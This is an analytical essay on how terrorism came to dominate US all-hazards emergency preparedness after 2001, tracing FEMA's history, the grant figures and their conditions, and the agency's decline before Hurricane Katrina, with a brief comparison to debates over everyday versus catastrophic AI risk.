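# Which threat comes to dominate an all-hazards agenda: salience, novelty and political sponsorship

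## What is an all-hazards agenda, and what does it mean for one threat to take it over?

In an all-hazards approach to emergency management, a government prepares for every kind of emergency with shared plans, staff and equipment, instead of running a separate programme for each. The approach covers both frequent hazards, which recur and are well known, such as floods, hurricanes and seasonal disease, and catastrophic threats, which are rare or unprecedented but could do very great harm, such as a nuclear attack. Sharing saves money, but time or money spent on one kind of emergency may not be available for another.

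The best-known dispute over that rivalry followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, when most new American preparedness money went to preparing for terrorism and critics said that preparation for floods, hurricanes and ordinary disease suffered as a result. A similar dispute has since developed over whether the everyday harms of artificial intelligence (AI) or the risk of catastrophe will end up getting most of the attention.

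### Planning for effects instead of causes

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster relief in the United States, explained the reasoning for the approach in its *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996), a handbook for state and local planners. The guide starts from the observation that the causes of emergencies vary much more than their effects. An earthquake, a flood and a hurricane can each drive people from their homes, so a town can write one plan for shelter and food and then adjust it for how fast the hazard arrives and how long it lasts. The guide lists eight emergency functions: direction and control (who commands), communications, warning, emergency public information, evacuation, mass care, health and medical services, and resource management. A plan has a basic part that sets out who is in charge, an annex for each function,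 and appendices for details specific to one hazard. FEMA allowed that a town could write a separate plan for each hazard but advised against it, because separate plans repeat the same work and a plan built around functions will also serve in an emergency that nobody foresaw.

In *DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, examined 36 capabilities that federal officials wanted police, firefighters, medical crews and other first responders to have. It found that 30 applied to both terrorist attacks and natural or accidental disasters. The needs differed most in prevention, since intelligence work may stop a bombing but cannot stop a hurricane. This is good evidence for shared planning, but the GAO counted capabilities without weighing them by cost, and much of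 the money may go to those that do not overlap. The political scientist Roberts pointed out in *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (2004) that training for weapons of mass destruction has little value in a hurricane or a tornado.

The approach also does not promise every hazard an equal share. The 1996 guide tells planners to rank hazards by how often they strike and how much harm they could do, and it notes that some methods give more weight to the harm. The weighting largely determines which threat ranks first. A planner who gives most weight to frequency will put floods first, but a nuclear attack may lead if the worst case counts for more. Roberts also argues that in practice the approach favours natural disasters, because skills such as warning, evacuation and damage assessment transfer easily between them, while terrorism and nuclear accidents require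 specialised preparation.

### FEMA from 1979 to 2000

In the 1970s, more than 100 federal agencies had some part in disasters and emergencies, according to FEMA's history. State governors had to deal with these agencies, and a 1977 study by the National Governors' Association found preparedness and response fragmented. In February 1978 the association called for a single federal office (Hogue and Bea, 2006, *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization*). President Jimmy Carter sent Congress a plan that June, arguing in *Federal Emergency Management Agency Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan* (1978) that merging five agencies would cut duplicate administrative costs. In remarks the same day, he said he wanted to use emergency resources for both natural disasters and civil preparedness.

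FEMA started on 1 April 1979. Over the following months it took over civil defence (the protection of civilians against enemy attack) from the Defense Department and disaster relief from the housing department. President Carter also made it responsible for planning to reduce the consequences of major terrorist incidents. John Macy, its first director, began work on a common system of direction, control and warning for everything from small local events to war.

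The merger was less complete in practice than on paper. Roberts writes that each programme brought its own political appointees and connections in Congress, and that the divisions had little to do with one another. Under President Ronald Reagan, the agency focused more on war and terrorism. Louis Giuffrida, its director from 1981 to 1985, asked FEMA's general counsel whether he could rename the agency the Office of Civil Defense, but he could not because its name was set in statute.

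The federal government responded slowly to Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. During Andrew, according to a later Hoover Institution essay, FEMA's national security division controlled the agency's satellite phones while its hurricane team resorted to buying walkie-talkies from Radio Shack. Congress ordered a review from the National Academy of Public Administration, which reported in 1993 that about 38 per cent of FEMA's staff and 27 per cent of its budget, excluding the disaster relief fund, served national security emergencies. The academy urged a move to domestic emergencies on an all-hazards basis. William Cumming, a lawyer who had served in FEMA's general counsel's office since the agency's creation, disputed the diagnosis. He told Roberts that FEMA had allowed disaster teams to use its national security equipment since 1984, and he thought the agency had too few people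 and too little money for both jobs.

James Lee Witt, who became director under President Bill Clinton in 1993, acted on the review. He abolished the directorate for national security emergencies, and more than 100 defence and security staff moved to other duties. In 1994 Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act. FEMA moved the $146 million that the act had technically authorised, and another $50 million of defence-related funds, to natural disasters and all-hazards programmes. The agency's reputation rose steeply. Roberts gives Witt much of the credit but notes that federal disaster spending grew in the same years, and that Witt was lucky to face no catastrophic disaster in his eight years.

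For Witt, "all hazards" meant putting programmes useful in any disaster before specialised ones. A long-serving employee criticised the result, telling Roberts, "I say he reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others." Witt's answer was that FEMA responded to more than 500 emergencies and major disasters during the 1990s, only two of which involved terrorism.

### The Department of Homeland Security and the Office for Domestic Preparedness

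Terrorism preparedness, meanwhile, developed outside FEMA. Roberts reports two accounts of how that happened. A former civil defence official said that he twice asked Witt to take on the training of first responders for terrorist attacks and that Witt refused. Witt said that he asked the Attorney General, Janet Reno, to hand over the office responsible and that she refused.

That office was the Office for Domestic Preparedness (ODP), which the Justice Department set up in 1998 to help state and local agencies respond to domestic terrorism. Government Executive's *Andrew Mitchell* (2003), a magazine profile, traces ODP's training and equipment programmes to the Defense Department. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *State and Local Domestic Preparedness Grant Programs* (2002) reports that the first year's $12 million for equipment reached only 41 of the 120 eligible large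 metropolitan jurisdictions, and that ODP's grants totalled about $151 million by the end of fiscal year 2001.

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which combined more than twenty federal organisations. FEMA and ODP both joined DHS in 2003, but emergency management went to one directorate and terrorism preparedness to another, Border and Transportation Security (Bea, Krouse and colleagues, 2003, *Emergency Preparedness and Response Directorate of the Department of Homeland Security*). The act also gave ODP the terrorism duties of the Office of National Preparedness, which FEMA had opened in 2001 (Congressional Research Service, 2005). This separated FEMA, which had the all-hazards tradition, from an office with a terrorism mission whose grants soon ran into billions of dollars.

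### What a hazard can lose

Displacement occurs when one threat gains money, staff time or attention at another's expense. Much of the argument about terrorism comes from confusing the different forms this takes. In an absolute cut, the losing hazard has less than it had before. In a loss of share, it has at least as much as before but a smaller part of the total. In a diversion of staff time, its budget stays the same but staff spend less time on it.

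A hypothetical example shows how the first two can confuse a debate. A county spends 100 a year on preparedness, mostly on floods. Then a national programme against terrorism triples the total.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Floods | 80 | 120 |
| Terrorist attacks | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 100 | 300 |
| Floods as a share of the total | 80% | 40% |

Flood money has risen by half, so a county official can truthfully say that no flood money was lost, while a critic reading the same table can truthfully say that floods lost half their share. If the flood budget had fallen to 70, that would have been an absolute cut, and there would have been much less to argue about.

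Budget figures can also hide a drop in the work done on a threat. If the county's ten planners each cut their time on floods from four days a week to two, flood planning falls by half, but no line in the budget shows it. At FEMA in 1993, national security took about a quarter of the budget but well over a third of the staff.

The figures can also mislead in the other direction because of dual use, which means buying equipment or training for one threat that also serves another. If 60 of the county's 180 for terrorist attacks pays for radios and generators that work just as well in a flood, then 180 of the total 300 is of some use in a flood: that 60 plus the 120 not budgeted for terrorism. This holds only if the flood team can get the equipment, and Hurricane Andrew showed that responders sometimes can't.

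Another problem is that nobody can observe what the budget would have been without the new threat. If the county's total would have stayed at 100, floods would still have received 80, and the terrorism programme brought them an extra 40. If the total would have grown to 200 anyway, with floods keeping their 80 per cent, they would have received 160 and are now 40 short. The break-even point is a total of 150, since 80 per cent of 150 is the 120 that floods actually received. Anyone who says that terrorism cost the flood programme money is therefore assuming that the budget would have grown by more than half without it, or that floods would have received more than 80 per cent. That may be true, but it needs evidence, because legislators who vote billions after an attack might otherwise have voted nothing for levees. Such evidence could include the trend before the attack or the path of a similar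 budget that the attack did not affect.

FEMA's 1994 transfer seems a simpler case, because the money already existed as civil defence money and then moved. Some doubt remains even there, because the armed services committees in Congress had lost interest in civil defence by then and might have let the money lapse if Witt had not found another use for it.

Displacement becomes capture when officials run a programme for many threats mainly to address one. No particular percentage separates the two. A programme's name does not reliably show whether it has been captured either, since FEMA (2024) still described itself as an all-hazards agency on its 45th anniversary, after several changes of emphasis. Capture is sometimes justified, because officials who rank hazards honestly should spend most of a programme's money on one threat if it accounts for most of the risk.

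### Salience, novelty and political sponsorship

Explanations of why one threat comes to dominate an all-hazards agenda usually appeal to how vivid it is, how new it is, or who wants it prioritized. These factors are distinct, but they can occur together. After 2001, terrorism was vivid and powerful people wanted it prioritized, so it is hard to tell which factor made it dominant.

Salience is how strongly a threat holds the attention of the public and officials at a given time. It often rises sharply after a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that draws attention to a problem. Hurricane Andrew made hurricanes highly salient in 1992, though they were already a familiar threat. A salient threat does not always get a programme. Television covered the hostage-taking at the 1972 Munich Olympics almost continuously, yet six years later the National Governors' Association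 found little coordinated planning by the states and the federal government for the consequences of terrorism.

Novelty is how new a threat is to the agenda, whether or not the danger itself is new. Terrorism was not new to FEMA's agenda in 2001, because Carter had assigned it to the agency in 1979, although the scale of the attacks was unprecedented on American soil. A threat can also be novel without causing public alarm or having a political sponsor, such as a contaminant that a few water engineers have just identified.

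Political sponsorship is backing from people with power over budgets, rules or organisation. It can sustain an old and unfashionable programme, as it did civil defence when FEMA began. The public had gradually lost faith in civil defence by then, and Roberts finds that its only significant support was in the bureaucracy and on congressional committees.

### Two opposite fears about AI

The dilution claim is that adding everyday AI harms, such as fraud or biased decisions, to a shared agenda weakens work on catastrophic AI risk. Everyday harms already have victims and keep producing new cases, so on this view they will take up the staff and money.

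The crowding-out claim is that attention to AI extinction risk, the possibility that AI could end humanity, takes attention or resources from present AI harms. On this view, officials are so absorbed by the prospect of extinction that they neglect the people AI systems already hurt.

The dilution claim predicts that when frequent and catastrophic harms share an agenda, the frequent ones will gain at the expense of the catastrophic ones, much as natural disasters gained at the expense of civil defence under Witt. The crowding-out claim predicts the reverse, which critics say happened after 2001. The two predictions cannot both be true of the same budget over the same years, though press attention could shift towards one kind of risk while money shifted towards the other. Both could be false if concern about one kind of risk increases total attention or funding, or if the same inspectors and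 tests serve both, because then neither has to lose.

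## How far did preparedness money and planning turn to terrorism after 2001?

The GAO report of July 2005, which found a large overlap between the capabilities needed for terrorist attacks and for natural disasters, also has the best count of where the money went. The leaders of a House subcommittee on emergency management had asked how far DHS was considering every type of emergency. The auditors reviewed appropriations and DHS's planning documents, and interviewed 69 first responder departments and state emergency managers in ten states. They chose the states for variety in hazards, population density and local government, not at random, and warned that the answers do not represent first responders in general. The interviews have an advantage over later testimony because the auditors finished in May 2005, three months before Hurricane Katrina, so the flooding of New Orleans could not have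 influenced the answers.

### Grants from 2001 to 2006

The GAO sorted DHS's first responder grants by the purpose Congress gave each one. In fiscal 2005 the terrorism group consisted of the State Homeland Security Grant Program (about $1.1 billion), the Urban Area Security Initiative for high-risk cities ($885 million) and the Law Enforcement Terrorism Prevention Program ($400 million). The all-hazards group consisted of Assistance to Firefighters Grants ($715 million), Emergency Management Performance Grants, which pay for state emergency planning ($180 million), and some small programmes ($65 million). For years before a programme existed, the GAO used its predecessor, if it had one. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

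| Fiscal year | Terrorism | All hazards | Total | All-hazards share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130.4 | 102.9 | 233.3 | 44% |
| 2002 (probable split) | 402.6 | 537.9 | 940.5 | 57% |
| 2003 | 2,500.0 | 918.0 | 3,418.0 | 27% |
| 2004 | 2,925.0 | 1,000.0 | 3,925.0 | 25% |
| 2005 | 2,385.0 | 960.0 | 3,345.0 | 29% |
| 2006 (proposed) | 2,640.0 | 720.0 | 3,360.0 | 21% |

The GAO does not specify which of the two amounts for 2002 belonged to which group. The split in the table is based on programme-level figures in *First Responder Initiative*, by the Congressional Research Service analyst Ben Canada (2003). His count is broader than the GAO's because it includes training run by ODP (the terrorism preparedness office) and all of FEMA's emergency planning account. In his count, firefighting and emergency planning received 56 per cent of the money in 2002, 27 per cent in 2003 and 23 per cent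 in 2004. These shares are close to the GAO's series if all-hazards grants had the larger amount in 2002. If they had the smaller amount, their share in the GAO's series was 43 per cent that year. In either case, the sharp fall came in fiscal 2003, the first full budget after the attacks.

Between 2001 and 2005, terrorism grants grew about eighteenfold and all-hazards grants about ninefold. Terrorism received roughly 72 cents of every extra dollar, and the all-hazards share fell from 44 to 29 per cent. All-hazards grants fell by 4 per cent in 2005, but terrorism grants fell by 18 per cent that year, so the lost money is very unlikely to have gone to terrorism.

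The administration's proposed 2006 budget, by contrast, would have cut all-hazards grants in absolute terms, by a quarter, while raising terrorism grants by 11 per cent. Most of the reduction was to come from firefighters' grants, which would have dropped from $715 million to $500 million. The cut did not last, if it was made at all. The firefighter programme received $662 million in fiscal 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Grants to State and Local Governments*.

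The ninefold growth in all-hazards grants is probably too high, because the 2001 figure looks incomplete. The Congressional Research Service (2003) puts firefighter grants alone at $100 million that year, which leaves only $2.9 million for everything else in the group. But Emergency Management Performance Grants already existed under a 1999 law. If the missing grants came to, say, $100 million, then all-hazards programmes started with 61 per cent of the money and grew less than fivefold. Their share would have fallen much more than the table suggests, and terrorism would not have had the majority that the GAO's count gives it before the attacks.

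The label "all hazards" also covers less preparation for floods and hurricanes than it seems to. Firefighters received three-quarters of the all-hazards money in 2005, under a programme meant to protect the public and fire crews from fire and related dangers. Some of what they bought must have helped in other emergencies, but grants for general emergency planning, which came closest to the all-hazards approach FEMA had promoted, made up only about 5 per cent of the total.

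Fear of terrorism probably increased funding for all-hazards programmes even as it reduced their share of the total. These programmes received $960 million in 2005. For them to get that much at their 2001 share of 44 per cent, the total would have had to grow more than ninefold, to about $2.2 billion, and Congress seems unlikely to have voted that much without the attacks. Canada notes that Congress had first authorised up to $100 million for firefighter grants in 2001 and $300 million in 2002, then raised the ceiling to $900 million a year for 2003 and 2004 after the attacks. When FEMA (2003) announced $165 million in Emergency Management Performance Grants, a significant increase, Tom Ridge, the Secretary of Homeland Security, described even this all-hazards money as help in the war on terror.

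Emergency planning money may have been cut in absolute terms, but the accounts are not good evidence that it was. FEMA's emergency planning account stood at about $443 million in 2003. Congress then abolished it, and the activities that Canada could still trace in the 2004 budget came to $240 million. That figure leaves out $40 million for Citizen Corps, a volunteer programme that had moved to another account, and Canada cautions that it leaves out other activities that had also moved.

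These figures cover only federal grants, which were a small part of what American governments spent on safety. The Congressional Research Service estimated that DHS's grants in these years averaged 1.39 per cent of state public safety spending. That percentage may understate their influence on preparedness, because public safety covers far more than disasters and a small grant can still determine what a department buys beyond its routine needs. Even so, a large shift in federal grants does not mean that state and local preparedness shifted as much.

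### Scenarios, exercises and the view from fire stations

In December 2003 President George W. Bush ordered DHS to set a national preparedness goal for all hazards. According to the GAO, the department began with 15 emergency scenarios that the White House's Homeland Security Council had devised, and listed every task responders would have to perform in them, more than 1,600 in all. DHS and its advisers judged about 300 of these critical and grouped them into the 36 capabilities that first responders were to build.

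Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks, including a nuclear explosion, anthrax, plague, a radiological bomb, a cyber attack and four chemical attacks. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, had no scenario of their own. FEMA's 1996 guide had allowed planners to give a hazard's potential harm more weight than its frequency, but the council did not rank the scenarios by likelihood at all.

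DHS officials gave several reasons for this. The country had long experience of natural disasters, with records of where and when they strike, but nothing comparable for terrorism. Any estimate of the likelihood of an attack would have been very uncertain. The council had also left out emergencies whose demands another scenario already covered, such as flooding, which comes with a major hurricane. Some state and local officials questioned whether all the scenarios were plausible and why so many concerned terrorism.

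The officials' defence has some force, because the scenarios were test cases. Responders need different capabilities for nerve gas than for a contaminated food supply, so planners who want to identify every capability need several kinds of attack on the list. Having twelve attacks among the 15 scenarios need not mean that attacks received four-fifths of the effort. DHS also found that responders would have to perform about 80 per cent of the tasks whatever the scenario. But the department also had to decide which capabilities to pay for first, which it could not do sensibly without some idea of likelihood, and the GAO complained that DHS had still not made clear how it would set priorities. The department did not expect its system for balancing investments to be fully running before October 2008. Until then it would keep awarding grants without a solid way of comparing risks.

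The evidence on exercises looks more lopsided but is thinner. NBC News obtained a government list from July 2004 of 222 forthcoming FEMA and homeland security exercises. *Was FEMA ready for a disaster like Katrina?* (Myers, 2005) reports that only two involved hurricanes, and the network's analyst William Arkin said both combined the hurricane with a terrorist attack. PBS (2006) also reported two hurricane drills among more than 200 exercises, perhaps from the same list. The count gives a morning's tabletop discussion the same weight as a week-long field exercise, and it does not show how many of the other 220 concerned terrorism. An exercise about a chemical attack may also include an evacuation, which is useful practice for a hurricane. Even with these limits, two in 222 is very few for a country with a hurricane season every year.

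Of the 69 first responder departments the GAO interviewed, 39 answered its question about DHS's training, exercises and grants, and 31 of those disagreed that these focused on all hazards. Asked about the difficulties they faced, 37 of the 69 said they needed more freedom to spend grants on the emergencies most likely to happen in their area. Ten said they were much more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

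Some of the departments' answers were more favorable to DHS. Twelve said radiological and biological attacks were among the events they were least prepared for and most worried about, which is a good reason to spend money preparing for them. And 61 said their emergency plans still covered all hazards, so the federal emphasis on terrorism had evidently not taken over local planning, at least on paper.

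Fire chiefs and police officers told GAO auditors in interviews that federal priorities differed from their own. Two months after the study came out, while New Orleans was flooded, Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) suggested that these interviews might have predicted the federal response to Katrina. The interviews cannot support that claim, because the auditors had no measure of whether anyone had become worse at handling a flood. The GAO said that without comparable performance standards, it was difficult to assess how the grants had affected responders' abilities at all.

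### How a terrorism purpose steered local spending

Much of the departments' frustration came from Congress's requirement that the largest grants have a terrorism purpose. That requirement passed through several layers of government before it reached fire stations.

By statute, money from the State Homeland Security Grant Program was for preparing for and responding to terrorism, the urban grants were for terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction, and the law enforcement grants were for preventing attacks. President Bush later called for an all-hazards approach in his order of December 2003, but he told DHS to place special emphasis on terrorism, so the grants' purposes stayed the same.

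ODP then used those purposes to write guidance on what states and towns could buy. In fiscal 2001 the office paid only for equipment, but it added planning, training and exercises as its budget grew. Its main state and urban grants rose from about $91 million in 2001 to about $2.7 billion in 2003, according to GAO's *Homeland Security: Management of First Responder Grant Programs Has Improved* (2005). For most of that time Congress divided the state grants into separate amounts for each activity. Canada reports that states could not move money between activities until April 2003, when an extra appropriation arrived as a lump sum.

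To receive their fiscal 2004 grants, states had to submit homeland security strategies for ODP's approval. They also had to pass most of the state grant on to local governments. A police or fire department sent its equipment request to a local, regional or state committee, which checked it against the federal guidelines. If the committee approved, the department could buy the equipment and seek reimbursement. Equipment took up about three-quarters of planned spending under both the state and the urban grants in fiscal 2004, so the guidance on equipment largely determined what the programme did.

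Reviewers had to establish whether a purchase served a terrorism purpose, not whether it was the best use of the money. They approved radios because responders need them in any attack, and the radios could then be used in floods too. They rejected equipment useful only in floods, even for a town that flooded every spring. The condition therefore excluded only the needs that floods or hurricanes do not share with terrorism, and it gave departments a reason to describe everything else in terms of an attack. Some departments probably never asked for things they expected a reviewer to refuse.

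Colonel Terry Ebbert, New Orleans's director of homeland security and public safety, asked to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed aluminium boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people trapped by flooding. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of the House committee that investigated the response to Katrina, records that his request was refused. Ebbert told the committee that what the city could buy with its urban grant was still closely tied to weapons of mass destruction, and that DHS's new all-hazards focus remained "elusive".

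The boats had a plausible terrorism purpose. The GAO's comparison of disasters with similar effects pairs floods with the sabotage of dams and dikes, and much of New Orleans lies below sea level behind levees. Whoever refused the request either applied a stricter standard than the law required or did not think of an attack on a levee. The committee's account does not identify who that was, so it is hard to tell whether the fault lay in the federal rules or in how an official read them. It also does not explain why the city did not buy such cheap boats itself. The refusal shows that the grant conditions could block a sensible purchase, though not how often they did.

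Alabama holds or joins about 50 emergency exercises a year, from classroom discussions to full-scale drills. State officials told the House committee that federal funding restrictions meant almost all of these had to include a terrorist threat, although the officials thought natural disasters much more likely. They added that most emergencies call for the same things anyway: evacuation, shelter, food, water, and coping without power or reliable communications. The committee observed that planners could use money for a weapons-of-mass-destruction exercise to test an evacuation, with the weapon "little more than pretext".

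How much Alabama lost depends on how seriously its planners took the pretext of terrorism. If they added a terrorist to a hurricane exercise and then practised for the hurricane, the only burden was some extra paperwork. But an exercise that really begins with an explosion diverted staff time from hurricane preparation, because it leaves out the days of warning a hurricane usually gives and so cannot teach officials when to order an evacuation. The committee did not establish which was more common.

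### The case that terrorism money served all hazards

DHS officials denied that the grants forced a choice between preparing for terrorism and preparing for natural disasters. Suzanne Mencer, a former director of ODP, told the House committee that a city could buy equipment for natural disasters as long as it could also use it in a terrorist attack. Mencer said some local officials saw the references to weapons of mass destruction and wrongly concluded that they could not buy equipment such as radios. Tim Beres, who had run ODP's preparedness programmes, said that grants in fiscal 2004 paid for more than $1 billion of dual-use equipment, including $925 million for communications systems that let different agencies talk to one another and $140 million for chemical protection suits.

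If those figures are right, and all the equipment came out of the $2,925 million in terrorism grants for 2004, adding Beres's $1,065 million to the $1,000 million in all-hazards grants means that about 53 per cent of the total was of some use in other emergencies. Counting only the all-hazards grants gives 25 per cent. Beres was defending a programme he had helped to run, though, and "dual use" is a generous description of some of the equipment. A chemical suit helps when a tanker spills its load but does little in a flood. Radios are a better example, since agencies that cannot talk to each other will struggle in almost any disaster.

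The overlap of 30 of the 36 capabilities also supports the officials. Five of the other six were for prevention. The sixth was the protection of critical infrastructure, and even there the GAO's auditors thought much of the work would help in other disasters. Shatterproof glass, for example, protects people from storms as well as bombs. An expert told the auditors that responders at the Pentagon on 11 September had handled five familiar jobs: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

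Of the 54 departments that answered a question about response, 37 said that responding to terrorism was very similar to responding to other disasters, or more similar than different. Departments also had practical reasons to want dual-use equipment. One official did not want purchases "rotting on the shelf". The argument is that crews stay proficient with equipment they use every week, so using it in ordinary emergencies also leaves them better prepared for an attack.

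This is strong evidence that terrorism money could help with other hazards, but the 30 capabilities do not show that the money was well spent on those hazards. A department can have a listed capability and still lack the equipment that a flood requires, as New Orleans lacked boats. The list also has six capabilities for terrorism alone and none for natural disasters alone. Equipment must also be maintained to remain useful. In 59 of the 69 departments, first responders named funding over several years as one of their main difficulties, and some worried that they could not maintain what they had bought if DHS stopped paying.

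The departments and DHS also disagreed about whether the rules had changed. DHS officials told the auditors that they had promoted more flexibility for dual use in fiscal 2005 in response to complaints, but that the rules had always allowed it and states should have asked if they were unsure. Both accounts can be true, because a permission does not affect what local officials buy if they do not know about it or do not trust it. The House committee largely agreed with DHS on the law, finding that a terrorism purpose did not rule out dual use, but it also recorded the complaints from Louisiana and Alabama.

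### The requirement after Katrina

Katrina loosened the condition but did not remove it. The fiscal 2006 guidance, which the House committee quotes, let states openly use their main homeland security grant to prepare for catastrophic events, and it mentioned the hurricane's aftermath and pandemic influenza. The work still had to build capabilities related to terrorism as well.

The share of the money reserved for police work against terrorism became permanent. In 2005 it was a separate $400 million programme, about 17 per cent of the terrorism grants. The administration's budget for 2006 proposed merging it into the state and urban grants and making recipients spend at least 20 per cent on terrorism prevention. Since 2007 the U.S. Code's section on *Terrorism prevention* has required at least 25 per cent of the combined state and urban money to go to law enforcement terrorism prevention,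 which includes sharing intelligence, strengthening likely targets and training for mass shootings. FEMA's *Supplemental Guidance for Law Enforcement Terrorism Prevention Activity Expenditures* (2016) reminded all recipients of this requirement.

By 2026 the minimum had risen again. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026), the application notice for states, requires them to put at least 35 per cent of their state and urban grants into law enforcement terrorism prevention and at least 30 per cent into five national priorities: crowded places, cybersecurity, election security, intelligence-sharing centres and task forces, and border and immigration enforcement. One project can count towards both minimums, so a state may be able to meet them with little more than a third of its grant. But states must show that every project under the two grants is clearly connected to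 preventing, preparing for, protecting against or responding to terrorism.

The grants have become much smaller. The state and urban programmes offer about $979 million between them in 2026, compared with almost $2.4 billion for the three terrorism programmes in 2005, and the fall is larger after inflation. Terrorism has kept its priority in the rules even though the surge of money that came with it has ended. The minimum for law enforcement is about $342 million, which is less than the separate law enforcement programme received in 2005 but twice as large a share of the total.

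The DHS notice still allows dual use on much the same terms as in 2006. Its example projects may be useful in disasters unrelated to terrorism, provided they also support the programme's terrorism goals. New Orleans could probably get its boats under this wording if it requested them for rescuing people after an attack on a levee, but the grant would not cover a request that mentioned only hurricanes.

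## Did the turn to terrorism weaken FEMA before Hurricane Katrina?

The turn to terrorism helped weaken FEMA before Hurricane Katrina, but it was only one of the causes. While terrorism grants were changing what states and cities bought, FEMA was losing its independence, part of its budget and many of its experienced staff. Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005. More than 1,500 people died, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), and tens of thousands along the Gulf Coast lacked basic essentials for almost a week. Several disaster researchers concluded that the turn to terrorism had left FEMA unable to handle a great hurricane, and they were largely right that the agency had declined.

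### FEMA's move into the Department of Homeland Security

President Bush's 2002 plan for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have enlarged FEMA's role by putting it in charge of all terrorism preparedness, so that states and cities could deal with one office. Congress instead gave that work to the Office for Domestic Preparedness because that office had a background in law enforcement. In Roberts's view, FEMA had itself resisted the new mission. FEMA became part of DHS on 1 March 2003.

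That September, Secretary Ridge proposed to move most of the remaining state and local grants to ODP as well. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, the House committee's report, Ridge and his aides thought preparedness now needed a law enforcement component and FEMA should concentrate on response and recovery. Michael Brown, FEMA's director, wrote to Ridge that the move would cut the department's responders off from the local governments they were supposed to support. Ridge overruled him, and by fiscal 2005 ODP was running even the general emergency planning grants.

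The states did not lose that money. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006), Louisiana's planning grant rose from about $4.0 million in 2000 to $5.8 million in 2005, and Mississippi's rose by half. These increases are hard to reconcile with History News Network's *Desert, Storm*, an excerpt from a history of the period, which says FEMA's main grants for state and local emergency management had shrunk from $270 million to $180 million by August 2004.

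FEMA lost influence over how states prepared. ODP wrote the yearly guidance for the planning grants without consulting FEMA's specialists in natural hazards, and FEMA's regional staff struggled to find travel money to attend state exercises. But FEMA had already given up much of this influence. In 1995 it closely supervised how states spent their grants, but in 2000, still under Witt, it merged several grants into one flexible payment and dropped a rule that had made states practise for a natural disaster at least once every four years.

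DHS also took over writing the national emergency plan. The Homeland Security Act had given FEMA that job, but the department assigned it first to the Transportation Security Administration, which relied on a contractor, and then to staff in the Secretary's office. The Secretary's staff finished the National Response Plan in December 2004. The plan created new posts and coordinating groups that FEMA and the states had nine months to learn before Katrina.

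In July 2005 Michael Chertoff, who had succeeded Ridge, announced plans to move FEMA's last preparedness functions into a new directorate (Hogue and Bea). The decision angered emergency managers, but it explains little about FEMA's response to Katrina, because the agency's preparedness division was still in place when the storm hit.

### Michael Brown's budget figures

In March 2005 Brown sent Chertoff a memo asking him to reunite all preparedness work under FEMA. Brown claimed that FEMA's operating baseline, which excludes disaster relief, had permanently fallen by 14.8 per cent since the agency joined DHS. He also claimed that FEMA had lost $80 million from its operating budget in fiscal 2003 and $90 million in fiscal 2004. He was arguing for more money and authority, and senior officials at DHS and the White House budget office denied that anyone had cut FEMA's budget.

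The dispute was mostly about what to call the losses. DHS gave the House committee its own list of transfers out of FEMA, and the totals almost exactly match Brown's annual amounts. The table groups the transfers by purpose, in millions of dollars.

| Purpose | 2003 | 2004 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness functions moved to ODP, and transport security | 16.1 | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| Starting up DHS | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
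| Audits and investigations of disaster relief | 21.4 | 22.0 | 43.4 |
| DHS management and shared services | 0 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| Total | 80.1 | 89.4 | 169.5 |

Only about a quarter of the money went to ODP or transport security, and most of that was transferred along with work that ODP had taken over. The clearest case of FEMA paying for security against terrorism is the $5.5 million that went to the Transportation Security Administration in 2003. The audit money paid for checks on disaster relief spending, and about 200 posts in FEMA's inspector general's office had moved to DHS in the merger. Another $30.6 million was left over from the 2002 Winter Olympics, so FEMA could not have counted on it every year.

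The charges FEMA paid toward running DHS probably did more harm. Michael Jackson, the DHS deputy secretary, told Senate investigators that the charges covered shared services, such as copier maintenance, at a lower unit cost. But Ken Burris, FEMA's acting chief operating officer, said that FEMA could no longer afford to replace people who left. Both statements appear in the Senate report's chapter *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*.

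Brown's percentage is harder to check. In the Senate's version, he testified that FEMA had lost $77.9 million between fiscal 2003 and 2005, which he said was 14.8 per cent of its discretionary spending account. That implies an account of about $526 million, but *FEMA, DHS, and Katrina* (Weitz 2006) puts FEMA's core operating budget at slightly under $1 billion, so Brown was probably using a narrower measure of the budget. DHS's chief financial officer, Andrew Maner, conceded a loss of only $25 million from the base budget.

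The DHS Office of Inspector General supports Brown's claim that FEMA's budget fell, but does not confirm his figure for how much. It found that FEMA's appropriations outside the disaster relief fund had fallen steadily since fiscal 2002, though part of that fall probably reflects grant programmes that moved to ODP. It also found that FEMA set aside 3 per cent of its budget for DHS programmes, but did not specify which budget it meant. Three per cent of the $3.1 billion that Congress enacted for FEMA in 2005 would be $93 million, close to the annual losses Brown reported, while 3 per cent of the core budget would be less than $30 million, close to Maner's figure. FEMA's operating budget was therefore very likely cut in absolute terms, but little of the money can be traced to work on terrorism.

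### Vacancies and response teams

About 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 permanent posts were vacant when Katrina struck. The heads of its preparedness, response and recovery divisions had all left since 2003, and eight of its ten regional directors were acting. The inspector general's reviewers found that FEMA was deliberately leaving 15 per cent of its positions unfilled to save money. They believed that vacancies had increased since the merger but could not measure by how much, because FEMA had recorded staffing baselines only since January 2005.

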